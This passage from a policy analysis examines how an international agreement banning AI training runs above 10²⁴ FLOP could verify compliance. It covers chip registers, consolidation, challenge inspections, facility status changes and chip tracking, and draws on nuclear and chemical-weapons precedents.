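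Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the figure of 16. With efficient software, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, in about a week, but would need two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. A lower figure would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues already expect 16 to be challenging, though they think the technical body might one day have to lower it to eight.

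The table sets out their estimates for clusters of different sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find | Target for registering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

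The times assume a faster number format and 50% utilization, which together make each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier calculation, which assumed 40% utilization.

The draft's limit is so strict that a cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites may well miss, could complete a forbidden run in less than two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with two proposals that forbid training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues. These proposals start to regulate clusters at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s respectively, or roughly 1,000 and 100 H100s. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

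Negotiators therefore cannot choose the training limit and the declaration size separately. A stricter limit can be broken at smaller sites, which inspectors are least likely to find. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a declaration size of 16 chips seems about right. If states had to declare only clusters of more than 100 chips, inspectors would have far fewer to find, but an owner could complete a forbidden run in four months on undeclared chips.

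### The 120-day deadline

Under the draft, states have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find, count and consolidate all of these clusters and submit a register of them. They then update the register at least every 90 days.

An appendix to the same draft contains the slower timetable in the table's last column. Authorities would spend the first 100 days on clusters above 100 chips and the next two years looking for those between 16 and 100. This conflicts with the faster timetable, under which a state that had searched honestly but missed a university's 40 chips would be in breach on day 121, probably along with every other party. Rivals could then no longer treat an undeclared cluster as a sign of bad faith, which is a main reason for having a list.

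It would be better to set separate deadlines for owners and the government. Every owner would have to report within 120 days, while the government would have to find unreported clusters in stages, starting with the largest. Scher and colleagues consider a staged approach in which states declare and consolidate sites above 100,000 chips within ten days and those above 10,000 within the next 30 days. They worry that this would give states more chances to hide chips. Requiring every owner to report early would weaken that objection, because anyone who used the extra time to hide a cluster would also have to file a false report.

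### Whether to move the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about the load of 100 H100s. Many of these data centers hold no AI chips, but inspectors would have to find out which ones do. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at some 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. An inspectorate of that size could cover the large AI sites but would struggle to cover thousands of small ones.

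The draft proposes moving chips from clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into a manageable number of secure facilities. The owners would keep title to the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, with added monitoring. For sizes in between, the decision would depend on whether inspectors could secure the existing site.

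Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one requires consolidation, which would be expensive. Somebody may have to build new data centers to receive the chips, which would be hard in 120 days. In the United States, the government might have to seize property and pay compensation. Scher and colleagues also suggest softer inducements, such as buying chips outright or subsidizing electricity for owners who move them. They think security features on the chips could eventually make consolidation unnecessary, but they expect good versions to take another two to five years.

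They also favour consolidating chips because rivals could then disable them more easily, which would discourage a state from breaking out of the agreement. The draft permits sabotage and even military strikes as a last resort against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. A defence ministry might reasonably see the register as a target list in the hands of its main rival. This concern matters little for the largest sites, because the rival's satellites have probably found them already. It matters more for the thousands of small clusters that are safe today because they are scattered.

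### Who controls the list

The draft specifies which clusters belong on the register. A state reports them but cannot declare one ineligible or remove it while its chips are still in use.

The NPT obliges all its members to accept IAEA safeguards except the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers. Those five have signed much looser voluntary-offer agreements for their civilian nuclear sites. Each state decides which facilities are eligible, the IAEA selects some of those to inspect, and the state can later withdraw a facility. Inspectors can vouch for the material at a selected site while it remains there, but they cannot draw conclusions about the rest of the country from this. A voluntary list of data centers would provide almost no evidence of restraint, because a state could withdraw a site, train a forbidden model there and then offer the site again.

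Safeguards in other states are partly voluntary too. The Additional Protocol is an optional agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, including to places where it suspects undeclared material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this a core weakness because the states of most concern can decline the most intrusive inspections.

The United States and China, both among the five nuclear-weapon states, would be the first countries to come under a binding list of data centers, but neither has accepted a comparable list for its whole civilian nuclear industry. The global ban on chemical weapons is a more encouraging precedent. Both countries joined it, and it required members to declare all their chemical weapons production plants. The United States also passed a law in 1998 to make its private companies comply.

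What even a binding list covers depends on who can change its terms. The head of the technical body could lower the figure of 16 in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the Council would have to approve the change, and either the United States or China could veto it.

### Military and intelligence sites

Some military and intelligence data centers will exceed 16 H100-equivalents, perhaps for work unrelated to AI. The draft keeps them on the register but allows physical access to be more limited. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring, fewer visits by foreigners and stricter security rules for those who enter. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states might find unequal treatment unfair.

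A more serious problem is that a state could move its forbidden training to wherever the checks are lightest. Under the draft, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about how an owner is using some hardware, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors must confirm that it stays off. This is a strong remedy, but each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States or China could apparently veto an order to switch off one of its own military data centers.

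Negotiators could cap the number of chips that each state may keep under lighter checks. With a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, 1,000 chips could reach that limit in only 12 days, so the cap would have to be smaller than most armed forces would accept. A higher limit would leave much more room for compromise.

### The first count

When the agreement starts, inspectors have no earlier record, so they have to build the baseline inventory from separate sources and check whether these agree. The IAEA does this for nuclear material. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a system centred on accounting for all the nuclear material in a state. For chips, the draft's register would list the location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Inspectors would compare the register with their on-site counts and with several years of sales records from chip and server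 makers.

Chips are objects that people can count, so a common objection to proposals for an "IAEA for AI" has less force against a baseline inventory. The objection, made in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, whereas AI capabilities offer nothing comparable to measure. It is a good argument against any scheme that tries to inspect capabilities. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site visits as an established, though invasive, way to confirm where chips are. It rates remote video walkthroughs, in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established, and these could save travel at small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers physical inspection ready to use now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous.

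Knowing how many chips there ought to be is harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organization Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. The facilities it could identify held only 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Governments that could demand sales records and question distributors would do much better.

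A discrepancy would probably still remain. Suppose a state declares two million chips and the sales records imply 2.1 million. A 5% error would be respectable in most inventories, and breakages and resale might explain it. But the difference is 100,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three hours.

Some owners have a reason not to declare their chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, and the Chinese government may not know where all of them are. An amnesty would probably get more of these chips registered than a threat of prosecution would. The offer to buy chips, which the draft extends to broken ones, would also help.

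### Checking the building as well as the chips

An inventory of chips covers only the rooms that inspectors see. The IAEA faces the same problem at nuclear facilities, and it verifies each facility's design to rule out other rooms. The state submits the facility's plans early, and inspectors visit during construction to check the building against those plans, while they can still see pipes and passages that concrete will later cover. They repeat this during the facility's life in case the operator has altered it.

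At a data center, inspectors would look for rooms missing from the plans, cable ducts that lead to neighboring buildings, and more power or cooling than the declared chips need. For example, a 30-megawatt site with 10,000 declared H100s would have room for some 20,000 more. The owner may be planning to expand, but inspectors would know to watch the spare capacity. Most of the data centers that matter at the start will already exist, and inspectors would have to check those using old plans, building permits and a thorough first visit.

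The draft's duty to declare applies only to clusters of chips, so an empty hall with a 100-megawatt power connection need not appear on the register. Inspectors might first learn of the building from the 14 days' notice that the draft requires before anyone moves chips. If owners had to declare large data centers when they applied for a building permit or a grid connection, inspectors could begin their checks long before any chips arrived.

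### Searching for undeclared sites

For large sites, satellites are the best starting point because they need no cooperation from the host. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site of 10,000 chips stands out because it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have. The 10-megawatt detection limit is based on one test, in which image-classification software recognized every data center above that size in satellite images and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, but the result fits what engineers know about cooling.

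A state could defeat these methods with enough effort. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that it might put a data center underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. It could also place one inside a power plant, where nobody would notice the extra load. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce, so a state might generate the power in secret.

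Electricity records have the opposite problem because they make too many innocent customers look suspicious. Data centers draw a high, steady load, but so do cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings and some factories. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

Below about 1,000 chips, inspectors have to rely mostly on documents and people. Scher and colleagues rate each method by the size of cluster it can help foreign inspectors find. They consider power data very useful for finding 10,000 chips but useless for 1,000, and they no longer count satellites as useful at 100. They rate supply-chain records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful even at 16 chips. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the one for whistleblowers seems generous. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower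 programmes work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A hidden site with 100 chips needs very few staff, and a government would choose them carefully.

To improve the odds, the draft would provide anonymous reporting channels, cancel confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports, and offer asylum to informants and their families. It does not promise them money, because a government might see that as paying its citizens to betray it. Financial rewards can be effective, though. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and gave three people $83 million in a case against Merrill Lynch. They also warn that a determined state could prevent its staff from contacting anyone, and suggest regular face-to-face interviews with employees as a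 partial remedy.

Customs and financial records can also reveal purchases that do not match any declared site. A buyer can avoid detection by using shell companies or old chips, but many of these records are held in the seller's country, where the suspected state cannot alter them.

### Who can block a challenge inspection

A tip or a gap in the sales records will rarely prove anything alone, so someone has to inspect the site. Under the draft, any party with credible information can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which proceeds only if every member of the Executive Council agrees. The host must then admit the inspectors within 24 hours. While the inspectors wait, officials from a party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the host and the state that made the request must approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections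 a year.

Twenty-four hours is short enough for a large site, because nobody can take 10,000 chips through a watched gate in a day, and inspectors need only find the chips to establish a violation. But three servers would fit in a van, and the 24 hours start only when the Council has agreed to the request. A host that sits on the Council would hear of the request sooner and could empty a small site before anyone was watching the gate.

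The quota of 20 visits a year is adequate only if states save it for well-founded suspicions. At that rate, inspectors would need almost seven years to visit all the American cryptocurrency mines. The agreement should therefore allow routine visits to unusual users of electricity without counting them against the quota.

The consensus rule is the most serious defect. The draft does not exclude the inspected state from the vote, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory or an ally's. States outside the Council would have no veto, so the procedure would bind everyone except the two countries most able to train a forbidden model.

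The rule can be defended, because both governments may be unwilling to sign without a veto and a refusal would itself arouse suspicion. The draft also lets the two countries gather their own intelligence, gives them everything the technical body learns, and allows either to act on credible evidence without the Council's permission. But if China refused a visit, the refusal would not show whether the site held forbidden chips or unrelated military secrets. The United States would then have to tolerate the doubt or turn to sanctions, sabotage or force, when a visit might have cleared the matter up.

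Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under Article IX of the convention, any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the host must receive the request at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, so the inspection goes ahead if the council is deadlocked. Neither the host nor the state that made the request takes part in the decision.

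A council of two cannot copy this, because excluding both states would leave nobody to vote. It could admit more members or do without a vote. The United States and China could each have the right to demand, say, 20 inspections a year on the other's territory without anyone's consent. The INF Treaty gave each side such a quota, but only for listed sites.

Even if nobody can veto an inspection, the right to request one may go unused when the violator has a powerful patron. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in the monitoring data would start an inspection without an accusation or a council vote.

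Automatic triggers would solve the veto problem, but only for sites that leave a trace in the data. A hidden cluster of 100 chips uses about as much electricity as an ordinary mid-sized business, and a site with its own generator may not appear in grid data at all. The suspected state would also supply much of the information. The triggers would therefore work best for large sites, which satellites can often find anyway. They would be of little use for acting on a whistleblower's report, which may be the only evidence of a small site. An agreement therefore needs automatic triggers for anomalies that anyone can measure and a right of challenge for all other cases.

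Governments would accept such a right more readily if it let them protect unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits a host to shield sensitive installations and propose alternatives to full access, provided it makes every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance. Inspectors at a suspected compute site would only need to determine whether the building holds an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The host could cover screens, papers and other equipment, as long as it opened enough rooms and racks for them to determine this.

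## Changing a facility's status without losing track of its chips

After inspectors count the chips at every designated facility, the register stays accurate for about a day, because owners keep changing their sites. An owner who switches off a site or sells its chips may ask for lighter monitoring. The request is often fair, since inspectors have little to do in an empty building, but a state that planned to refill the building in secret would make the same request.

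The table lists seven proposed statuses for a data center. "Inference" means running finished models. The fourth column gives estimates of how long an owner would need to start a forbidden training run from each status.

| Status | Evidence needed to enter it | Monitoring that remains | Time to reverse | Who certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | Plans, grid contract, a visit while ducts and cables are still visible | Design checks, a watch for chip deliveries | Weeks to months | The state declares, the inspecting body confirms |
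| Operating, training allowed | Full chip count, map of the network, list of planned work | Continuous | None, since the site can already train | Inspecting body |
| Operating, inference only | The same, plus limits on the links between machines | Continuous | Hours to days | Inspecting body |
| Powered off | Full chip count, seals on the disconnected power supply | Seals and cameras that report at once, a power meter outside the site, visits | Hours to days | Inspecting body |
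| Converted to other computing | Proof that every AI chip has reached another declared site or a shredder | Access at any time for ten years | Weeks to months | Inspecting body, unless a main party objects |
| Emptied | The same proof, and a walk through every hall | Short-notice visits, satellite images, grid data | Weeks to months | Inspecting body, unless a main party objects |
| Demolished | The same proof, and a visit after the building and its grid connection have gone | Satellite images, a right to revisit the land | A year or more | Inspecting body |

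This table's sequence of phases is adapted from the IAEA's, the ten years of access come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the rule that inspectors must keep verifying powered-off chips comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The rest is a synthesis, and no treaty or draft agreement contains the table itself. The reversal times are rough estimates that nobody has measured.

The reversal time should determine how often inspectors visit. If an owner needs two months to refill an empty building, monthly visits would catch the work in progress, but if the owner can restart a site overnight, only instruments that raise an alarm immediately would help.

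A state should be free to move a site into a more closely monitored status simply by declaring the change. If it wants to move a site into a less closely monitored status, the old monitoring should continue until the inspecting body has certified the change. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly like this for former weapons plants. The rules are in a part of the convention's annex, *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections. A state that wants to use a plant temporarily for destroying weapons may not remove any seals until it has agreed with the OPCW's inspectors how they will monitor the change. If a state and the OPCW's council cannot agree on how to verify a plant's destruction or conversion, inspectors stay on site and monitor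 it continuously, which gives the state a good reason to reach an agreement.

The same default would make the veto in Scher and colleagues' draft less harmful here than it is for challenge inspections, because the existing monitoring would continue if China or the United States blocked a certificate. Either country could abuse the veto to keep inspectors in a rival's harmless building, but that would only be a nuisance.

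### Switching off and closing down

The IAEA safeguards glossary distinguishes three conditions that an owner might loosely call "closed". A shut-down facility has stopped operating but still contains nuclear material and could restart quickly. A closed-down facility has stopped operating for good and its nuclear material has been removed. A facility is decommissioned only when the agency has determined that the equipment essential to its use has also been removed or no longer works.

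The owner's intentions barely affect a facility's category. A reactor that its operator has permanently stopped still counts only as shut down while any nuclear material remains inside. Under a corresponding rule for data centers, a site would count as powered off, not emptied, until the last AI chip has left, even if the owner promised never to switch it on again.

In states with comprehensive safeguards, the obligations on a facility last until the IAEA itself has determined that it is decommissioned, according to *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle*. Wagman explains in *Applying Nuclear Safeguards During Decommissioning* that more than 200 nuclear facilities had permanently stopped operating by March 2023, and that inspectors must establish at each one that all the nuclear material has gone to a known location and all essential equipment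 is gone or inoperable. Routine inspections end once both are established.

Continuing to verify old sites need not take much work. Sandia National Laboratories' *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities* (2022) notes that safeguards require less effort as material and essential equipment leave a site.

The second of the IAEA's two tests is hard to apply to a data center. A reactor core has few other uses, so once an operator removes it, the building is no longer a reactor. Apart from its chips, a data center's essential equipment is a large power supply, cooling and network cables, which any other data center needs too. An emptied site would therefore stay in the closed-down phase as long as it remained useful for computing. An owner who wanted to use the building as a warehouse could end that phase by removing the transformers and the cooling plant,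 which take months to replace. Inspectors could then treat the site much like a demolished one.

Powered-off sites need the most care because their chips are still in the racks and could be switched back on. Under Scher and colleagues' rule for hardware that inspectors cannot vouch for, the chips at these sites would include the least trusted in the world. The Chemical Weapons Convention's closure rules show in detail how to keep equipment inactive. States disconnect production equipment, fit blanking plates to pipes so that no chemicals can enter, and block road and rail access for heavy transport. They may carry out maintenance only for safety, and may not replace process equipment. The equivalent at a data center would be to disconnect and seal the power feeds, unplug the cables between servers, and close the loading bays. The owner could repair a leaking roof but could not install newer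 chips.

The convention allows up to four inspections a year at each of these plants, normally with 48 hours' notice. That is enough for a chemical plant, where inspectors have also installed devices that show whether production has resumed. But a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three hours, and inspectors who read the seals only once a quarter could discover it up to three months late. The seals would therefore have to transmit an alarm, and a power meter outside the fence would give a second record if they failed.

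### The reactors that heated two cities

In 1997 the United States and Russia agreed not to restart the plutonium production reactors they had shut down, and each let the other's monitors visit to check. A permanently shut down reactor is easy to monitor, and this part of the agreement caused little trouble.

Three Russian reactors still made weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia could not simply close them because they also supplied heat and electricity to the cities of Seversk and Zheleznogorsk. The original plan was to modify their cores by 2000 so that they could keep heating the cities without making it. The two governments later dropped that plan and arranged for fossil-fuel plants to replace the reactors. The last reactor closed in 2010, a decade after the original deadline.

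An inference-only data center is a similar compromise, since its owner wants to give up the dangerous use of its machines and keep the harmless one. Judging by the reactors, replacing such machines can be easier than modifying them, and negotiators should ask early who depends on a site. If a country's banks and hospitals run on one data center, the government will not shut it down on schedule, whatever the treaty requires. An agreement could let such a site operate under continuous monitoring until another can take over its customers.

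### Converting a site to other work

Article V of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the copy on Lewik, lets a state ask to convert a former weapons plant to peaceful work only "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The state must justify the request and explain how it will prevent the plant from remaining on standby for weapons production. Inspectors visit within 90 days. The conference of all member states then decides, and if any member objects, the states concerned can consult for up to 90 days. After approval, there are another 90 days to agree on how inspectors will verify the conversion, and work cannot begin until those arrangements are agreed.

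To convert a facility, the state must destroy all specialized equipment and remove every feature that distinguishes the building from an ordinary chemical plant. The converted plant may not handle the chemicals of greatest concern. For ten years after the OPCW's director-general certifies the conversion, inspectors may enter at any time, see every area and take samples. The state must also report each year during this period on what the plant does. The OPCW's council then decides what verification should continue.

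Scher and colleagues count 97 production plants that states declared. By 2014, states had used this procedure to convert about 20 of them to peaceful purposes.

Three parts of this transfer well to data centers: an outside body approves the change, access continues for years afterwards, and exit at the end of that period requires a decision instead of happening automatically. The ten-year figure is probably about right. It would cover two generations of chips if each lasts five years, and by the end inspectors would know whether the new use was genuine.

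The convention's process would be too slow for an industry that replaces its equipment every few years. If each step took the full time allowed, nine months would pass before work could start, not counting the wait for the conference to meet. That is 15% of the life of a chip that lasts five years. For data centers, the inspecting body could certify ordinary conversions within a few weeks and refer only disputed ones to a political council.

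Destroying all specialized equipment would also be expensive. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, the chips at a site of 100,000 would cost about $3 billion new, and another buyer could put them to legitimate use. Governments lost little by scrapping a nerve agent reactor because nobody else wanted one. Most chip owners would accept conversion only if they could sell their chips. The building would then be harmless because the chips had moved elsewhere, so the certificate would be only as reliable as the record of where they went.

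Scher and colleagues' draft would ask states to avoid housing AI chips with other computing hardware, which would make conversions easier to check. An inspector who found even one AI server in a converted hall would know that something was wrong. In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues concede that mixing the two is common today and that separating them may not be worth the inconvenience. A reasonable compromise would be to allow mixing in general but not in converted halls.

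The convention also requires a plant that a state has temporarily converted for destroying weapons to take at least as long to reactivate as a plant that is closed and under maintenance. An inference-only site would fail any such test, because its owner might need little more than a change of software to begin training. Scher and colleagues' draft would let inspectors slow the links between chips, which makes training harder while leaving most inference possible. The next section discusses how well inspectors could check this, but even if the method works, inference-only status should not reduce a site's monitoring. The status can still allow a site to operate at all under an agreement that bans large training runs.

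### Going back to old sites

A certificate can be wrong, and a building can change again after inspectors have left. Arms control treaties have dealt with this by giving inspectors a right to return. The text of START I, in the US Department of State's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, lists close-out inspections, which confirmed that a site had closed, separately from inspections of formerly declared facilities, in which inspectors could return later to check whether the site was still out of use.

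New START kept the second right but simplified the system. It had only two types of inspection, and visits to formerly declared sites came under the second type, which each side could use eight times a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). A visit to an old site therefore used up part of the allowance for storage depots and other places where missiles might actually be, so a state would usually choose to inspect one of those instead.

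The IAEA has a similar right under the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit facilities that a state has declared decommissioned (*The Model Protocol Strengthening IAEA*). The United Kingdom's version limits these visits to what is needed to confirm that status and requires at least 24 hours' notice, or as little as two if inspectors are already on the site for other reasons (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2024)). Inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and apply seals.

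A data center leaves no equivalent of radioactive traces. If an owner refills an emptied hall, trains a model and removes the chips again, a later visitor may find no evidence except dust marks and a large electricity bill. A right to return is therefore useful mainly while the chips are in the building, and inspectors need a way to know when to visit. Grid data could help at a large site, because a building declared empty should draw almost no power. Like visits to other sites with unusual electricity use, these visits should not count against a quota.

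A compute agreement will also need the right to visit former sites for longer than most agreements do. Iran resumed enrichment at its Fordow site after agreeing to convert it, which suggests that a state can quickly reverse a conversion if the building stays intact. For an emptied data center, the right to visit should last at least as long as the building keeps a large grid connection.

### Following the chips

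In the precedents above, the sensitive equipment mostly stays in place until someone destroys it, but an owner can truck a rack of AI servers to another site overnight, and the used chips will train a model just as well there. Each chip therefore needs its own status and a record that continues after the facility's record is closed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also offers some precedent for this. It requires states to declare every transfer of weapons production equipment since 1 January 1946, including the recipient, the date and, if known, what became of the equipment. For transfers before 1970, a state that lacks full records may declare the information it has and explain the gaps. An agreement on chips would need only a few years of records, and chip sellers have most of them.

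Nuclear safeguards follow material even more closely. When a state exports nuclear material, safeguards in that state end only once the recipient has taken responsibility for it. When spent fuel is removed from a closing reactor, the IAEA typically installs extra cameras or other monitoring equipment, and inspectors verify the move to the new store to maintain continuity of knowledge. A container of chips should likewise remain the sender's responsibility until inspectors have counted the chips at the destination. Otherwise the sender and receiver can blame each other for missing chips.

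Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires states to give at least 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad. Each transfer needs approval from the agreement's technical body, and inspectors may watch it. For a shipment abroad, both states must agree with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. The body normally approves sales between members but not sales to countries outside the agreement.

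Fourteen days is reasonable for a planned sale but awkward for daily repairs. If 2% of the chips at a site of 100,000 fail each year, the site will need to send out more than five a day on average. An agreement could give standing approval for shipments between a data center and a declared repair depot, with monthly reconciliation of the chips sent and returned.

The draft also lets owners move chips in an emergency and notify the technical body as soon as practicable. Some exception is needed for events such as fires and floods, but as written, a state could use this one to scatter its chips quickly, for example if it feared an attack on them. It would be safer to let owners move chips without prior notice only to sites already on the register.

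**Small lots** are a more serious gap. The draft does not require monitoring for sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents, and it forbids states from breaking up larger clusters to evade the rules. But ordinary resale could have the same effect without any intent to evade. A company that closed a site of 100,000 chips could sell them in 6,250 lots of 16 to universities and small firms. The technical body would track each sale, but nobody would monitor the chips after delivery.

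Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and decided against it, partly because they do not expect many loose chips to remain after the first count. That seems right for the agreement's first year, but the second-hand market will keep adding more. Under IAEA rules, a state can obtain an exemption for small quantities of nuclear material, but safeguards apply again if it stores or processes them together with safeguarded material, and some reporting may continue in the meantime. A similar rule would help with chips. Any chip that had ever been on the register could stay there after its sale. The new owner would not need inspections but would have to confirm each year that the chip was still in use, and report any resale.

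**Broken chips** need a strict rule because an owner could easily explain a missing chip by claiming it had failed. The draft counts broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until the technical body has certified that they were destroyed under supervision. It also forbids salvaging or reselling their components without permission. New START treated missiles the same way, counting them toward the treaty's limits until their owner had converted or eliminated them by the agreed procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) explains.

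The IAEA ends safeguards on material once it is consumed, diluted beyond use or made "practicably irrecoverable". For a chip, this could mean shredding the processor and its attached memory in front of a camera or an inspector. Until then, broken chips could be treated like the IAEA's retained waste, which is material that seems unrecoverable for now but stays in storage under safeguards. Owners would need an incentive to hand in their chips for shredding. The draft allows limits on how many new chips factories may produce each year, so an agreement could tie an owner's right to buy new chips to certificates for destroyed ones.

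Counting chips will not reveal that someone has swapped a working chip for a dead one with the same label. Inspectors could switch on a random sample and test it. If 100 of a site's 100,000 chips were dead replacements, testing 1,000 chips would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one, and testing 3,000 would have about a 95% chance. Testing 3,000 chips would be tedious but feasible at a big site every year or so, and the prospect of such a test would deter an operator with a lot to lose.

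### When a chip factory closes

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, monitors follow new chips from the factory until someone installs them in a declared data center. If a monitored plant closes or switches to other products, the technical body oversees the change, and monitoring ends if the body is satisfied.

This exit looks too easy for a plant that changes products. According to the draft's commentary, some of the processes used to make AI chips also make other chips, such as those in smartphones. A factory could switch to phone chips under supervision, stop being monitored, and still have nearly everything it needs to switch back. Another clause in the draft applies monitoring to any plant "potentially producing AI chips", which could cover such a factory, but the exit clause seems to release it. Negotiators would have to specify which clause prevails.

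The draft's own reasoning supports monitoring converted chip factories for longer. It treats manufacturing equipment more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can supply chips for many. By that logic, inspectors should have access to a converted chip factory for at least ten years, the period the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them at a converted weapons plant. The INF Treaty tied its gate monitoring to production, so inspectors regained the right to monitor if assembly resumed. A chip agreement could do the same if inspectors kept enough access to notice that production had resumed. But if a plant has sold or scrapped its equipment, monitoring there could end once each machine appeared in the records of a new owner or a scrapyard.

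### Illustration: fifteen years of one site

The following site is invented, and its training times use the same assumptions as the draft's.

In year 0, a company gets permission to build a data center with a 150-megawatt grid connection. The register lists the site as under construction, and inspectors compare the building with its plans before the walls are closed up.

In year 1, 100,000 H100s arrive in 12,500 servers. Inspectors match their serial numbers with the factory's records and certify the site as operating with training allowed.

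In year 4, the owner changes the site to inference only. Inspectors slow the links between the servers, but no chip has moved, so the level of monitoring stays the same.

In year 6, the owner replaces all the chips with 30,000 newer ones, each equivalent to four H100s. The number of chips falls by 70%, but the site's capacity rises to 120,000 H100-equivalents. A register that listed only the number of chips would make the site appear to have shrunk.

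The owner ships 60,000 of the old chips to a declared site abroad, sells 38,000 to declared sites at home and keeps 2,000 broken ones in a locked cage until the shredder arrives. The foreign site counts only 59,940. The missing 60 are 0.1% of the shipment, but together they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than seven months. The exporting state remains responsible for them, which gives its police a reason to search the route promptly.

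In year 9, a power shortage forces the owner to switch the site off for eight months. Inspectors seal the power feeds. One weekend, the alarm on a seal stops transmitting. Counting the chips on Monday cannot show whether they ran on Saturday, but the grid operator's meter outside the fence recorded almost no load, so the inspectors can still vouch that the chips stayed off that weekend.

In year 11, the owner converts half of the halls to data storage and weather forecasting on ordinary processors, and 15,000 AI chips move to other sites. The inspecting body certifies the conversion only after the receiving sites have counted the chips. Inspectors may then enter the converted halls at any time until year 21.

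In year 13, the other 15,000 chips leave and those halls become empty. In year 15, the owner demolishes the whole building. That leaves no converted halls to visit, so the file on the site closes six years early.

By then the owners of the first 100,000 chips have shredded nearly all of them. But 4,000 of the newer chips are still in use in other buildings. Together they have the computing power of 16,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. If inspectors had kept their records by building, they would have lost track of these chips in year 11 or 13, without anyone breaking a rule.

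### Illustration: a ledger of ten million chips

The IAEA checks a facility's accounts with a simple sum, which works equally well for a country or for the whole world:

missing = opening count + arrivals − departures − closing count

In a fleet of 10 million chips that each last five years, about 2 million new chips arrive each year and about 2 million old ones, or some 5,500 a day, are shredded. If the closing count is 9,990,000, then 10,000 chips are missing, or 0.1% of the fleet.

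Chips are countable items, so measurement error can't explain the missing 10,000. When nuclear inspectors check countable items such as fuel rods, the difference between the records and the count should be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem they should investigate. A loss of 0.1% would be within the expected measurement error at many nuclear plants, but those plants handle gases, liquids and powders, which nobody can measure perfectly. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% when it closes the accounts of a uranium enrichment plant, and 1% at a plant that reprocesses plutonium.

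The losses also accumulate. If the same number disappears each year and each missing chip works for another five years, the hidden stock levels off at

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 5 = 50,000 usable chips.

This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. If chips of all ages are equally likely to go missing, each has on average only half its life left, and the stock levels off at 25,000. Some chips will also be listed as missing only because of clerical errors, for example when somebody shreds a chip without filing the certificate. But an owner who cares little about running costs may keep using a chip for eight years, which would raise the upper limit to 80,000.

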